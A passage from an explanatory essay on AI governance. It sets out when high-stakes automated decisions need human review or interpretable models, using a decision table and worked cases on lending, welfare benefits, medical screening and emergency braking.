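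MASAI shows that the kind of evidence Green wants can be obtained. The trial compared the whole system of software and radiologists with the existing one, and took nearly five years from the first participant to the final results. A small benefits office could not run such a trial, but it could plant errors in a sample of files or check a few hundred decisions by hand.

### Matching the requirement to the decision

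No single rule fits every high-stakes system, because the conditions that make oversight or interpretability useful vary from one decision to another.

| Question | If yes | If no |
|---|---|---|
| Can the deployer afford proper review of every case? | A person can consider each case. | Reviewers should concentrate on uncertain, harmful or contested cases, and the deployer should audit the rest. |
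| Is there time for a person to act before the harm occurs? | A reviewer can approve or stop individual decisions. | The deployer has to rely on tests and limits set in advance. |
| Does the reviewer have information that the system lacks? | Individual review may correct errors. | Review is likely to add little, so effort is better spent on the model and its data. |
| Can anyone find out later whether the decision was right? | Good test results can justify an opaque model. | People need to be able to examine the rule itself. |
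| Does the deployer owe the affected person reasons? | The model should be interpretable, unless the deployer can explain its decisions faithfully in another way. | A tested opaque model may be acceptable. |

**Credit.** The lender needs both interpretability and human oversight, but it does not need an officer for every decision. It has too many applications to spend ten minutes on each, it owes applicants reasons, and it can check repayments only for the people it accepts. These conditions favour an interpretable model for every application. Officers can then review applicants near the cut-off and anyone who contests a refusal, provided that they look at payslips and bank statements and listen to explanations such as the carer's. Reviewing 1,000 files a month at ten minutes each would take about 167 hours, slightly more than one officer works in a month.

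**Benefits.** The law sets out who is entitled to a benefit, so the calculation of entitlement should be interpretable enough for an official to name the condition that a claimant fails to meet. Stopping a payment or demanding money back can leave a family unable to buy food or pay rent before it can appeal, so a person with access to the claimant's documents should approve those decisions before they take effect. Software could approve straightforward claims alone, because a mistaken payment does the claimant less immediate harm, though a later demand for repayment could still hurt her. Someone should also regularly compare how often the system flags different groups, because no official can see those rates from her own files.

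In medical screening, a radiologist can look at the whole image and has time to do so before the patient gets her result. Biopsies and cancers diagnosed between screenings later reveal many of the mistakes. If the software flags a scan, the patient needs an explanation of her diagnosis, which the biopsy can provide. An opaque model with human review is reasonable if a trial has shown that the two work well together. The case for removing the last reviewer is weaker because fewer trials have tested it. A clinic with no specialist might still reasonably use a tested autonomous system if its patients would otherwise go unscreened.

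**Emergency braking.** A car travelling at 50 kilometres an hour covers about 14 metres every second, so nobody has time to approve the decision to brake, and an explanation on the dashboard would only distract the driver. The manufacturer has to test the system beforehand, including for false alarms that could cause a rear-end collision, and should limit when the car may brake by itself. Engineers need to understand the system well enough to correct its faults, and after a crash investigators need a record of the car's speed, what its sensors detected and when it braked.
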